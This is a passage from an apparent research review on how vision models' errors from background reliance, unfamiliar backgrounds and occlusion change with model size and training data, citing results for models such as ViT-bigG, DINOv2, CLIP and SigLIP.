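The first three rows give a rare comparison of model sizes with the training data held fixed. ViT-bigG is several times larger than ViT-L and makes slightly fewer errors overall, but the background causes errors just as often. When the object is smaller in the frame, the share of errors caused by the background roughly doubles, to 35.5% for ViT-L and 32.7% for ViT-bigG.

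Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the quality of the training data influences background reliance as much as size does, but their figures support this only weakly. Among the ViT-L models, the one trained on DataComp-1B, a curated collection, makes the fewest errors from relying on the background. But the ViT-B/32 model trained on DataComp-1B makes more of these errors than OpenAI's ViT-B/32. Those two models also take images of different sizes, which may explain part of the difference.

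Abbas and Deny saw signs in 2022 that better networks use the background differently. The weaker networks lost accuracy when only the background rotated, as if upright scenery had been helping them. Only the best networks improved when a plain grey background replaced the natural one, which suggests that they were sensitive to the mismatch between a tilted object and an upright scene.

Scale has helped less with unfamiliar backgrounds than with viewpoint. Larger models make fewer mistakes on them, mainly because they make fewer mistakes of every kind. Every model in Bersch and colleagues' recent test still lost accuracy as the scene became less related to the object.

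### Occlusion

Larger networks and more data reduced the steep losses from NVD's rendered occluders but did not remove them. Yeasmin and colleagues sorted their photographs by how much of the object was visible. DINOv2's representation of pose degraded least as the visible share dropped below a quarter. DeiT III's score hardly changed, but only because it was already low, at 0.53 to 0.57 throughout.

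Training on web images and captions doesn't seem to help much with partial views, where CLIP models scored below the trend. Further training on ImageNet improved their results on these views, which suggests that the weakness comes more from the training method than from the number of images.

Occlusion differs from viewpoint because more training can make an odd angle familiar but can't restore the hidden part of an object. In some of the CO3D video frames that Michalkiewicz and colleagues classed as accidental views, something is briefly in front of the object. SigLIP lost 18.6 points on these frames, compared with only 0.8 on unfamiliar views. The best of the nine models, a large ConvNeXt, lost 12.4. The best network in Kassaw and colleagues' test was already close to human performance under real occlusion, so larger models may improve little except with fence-like occluders.
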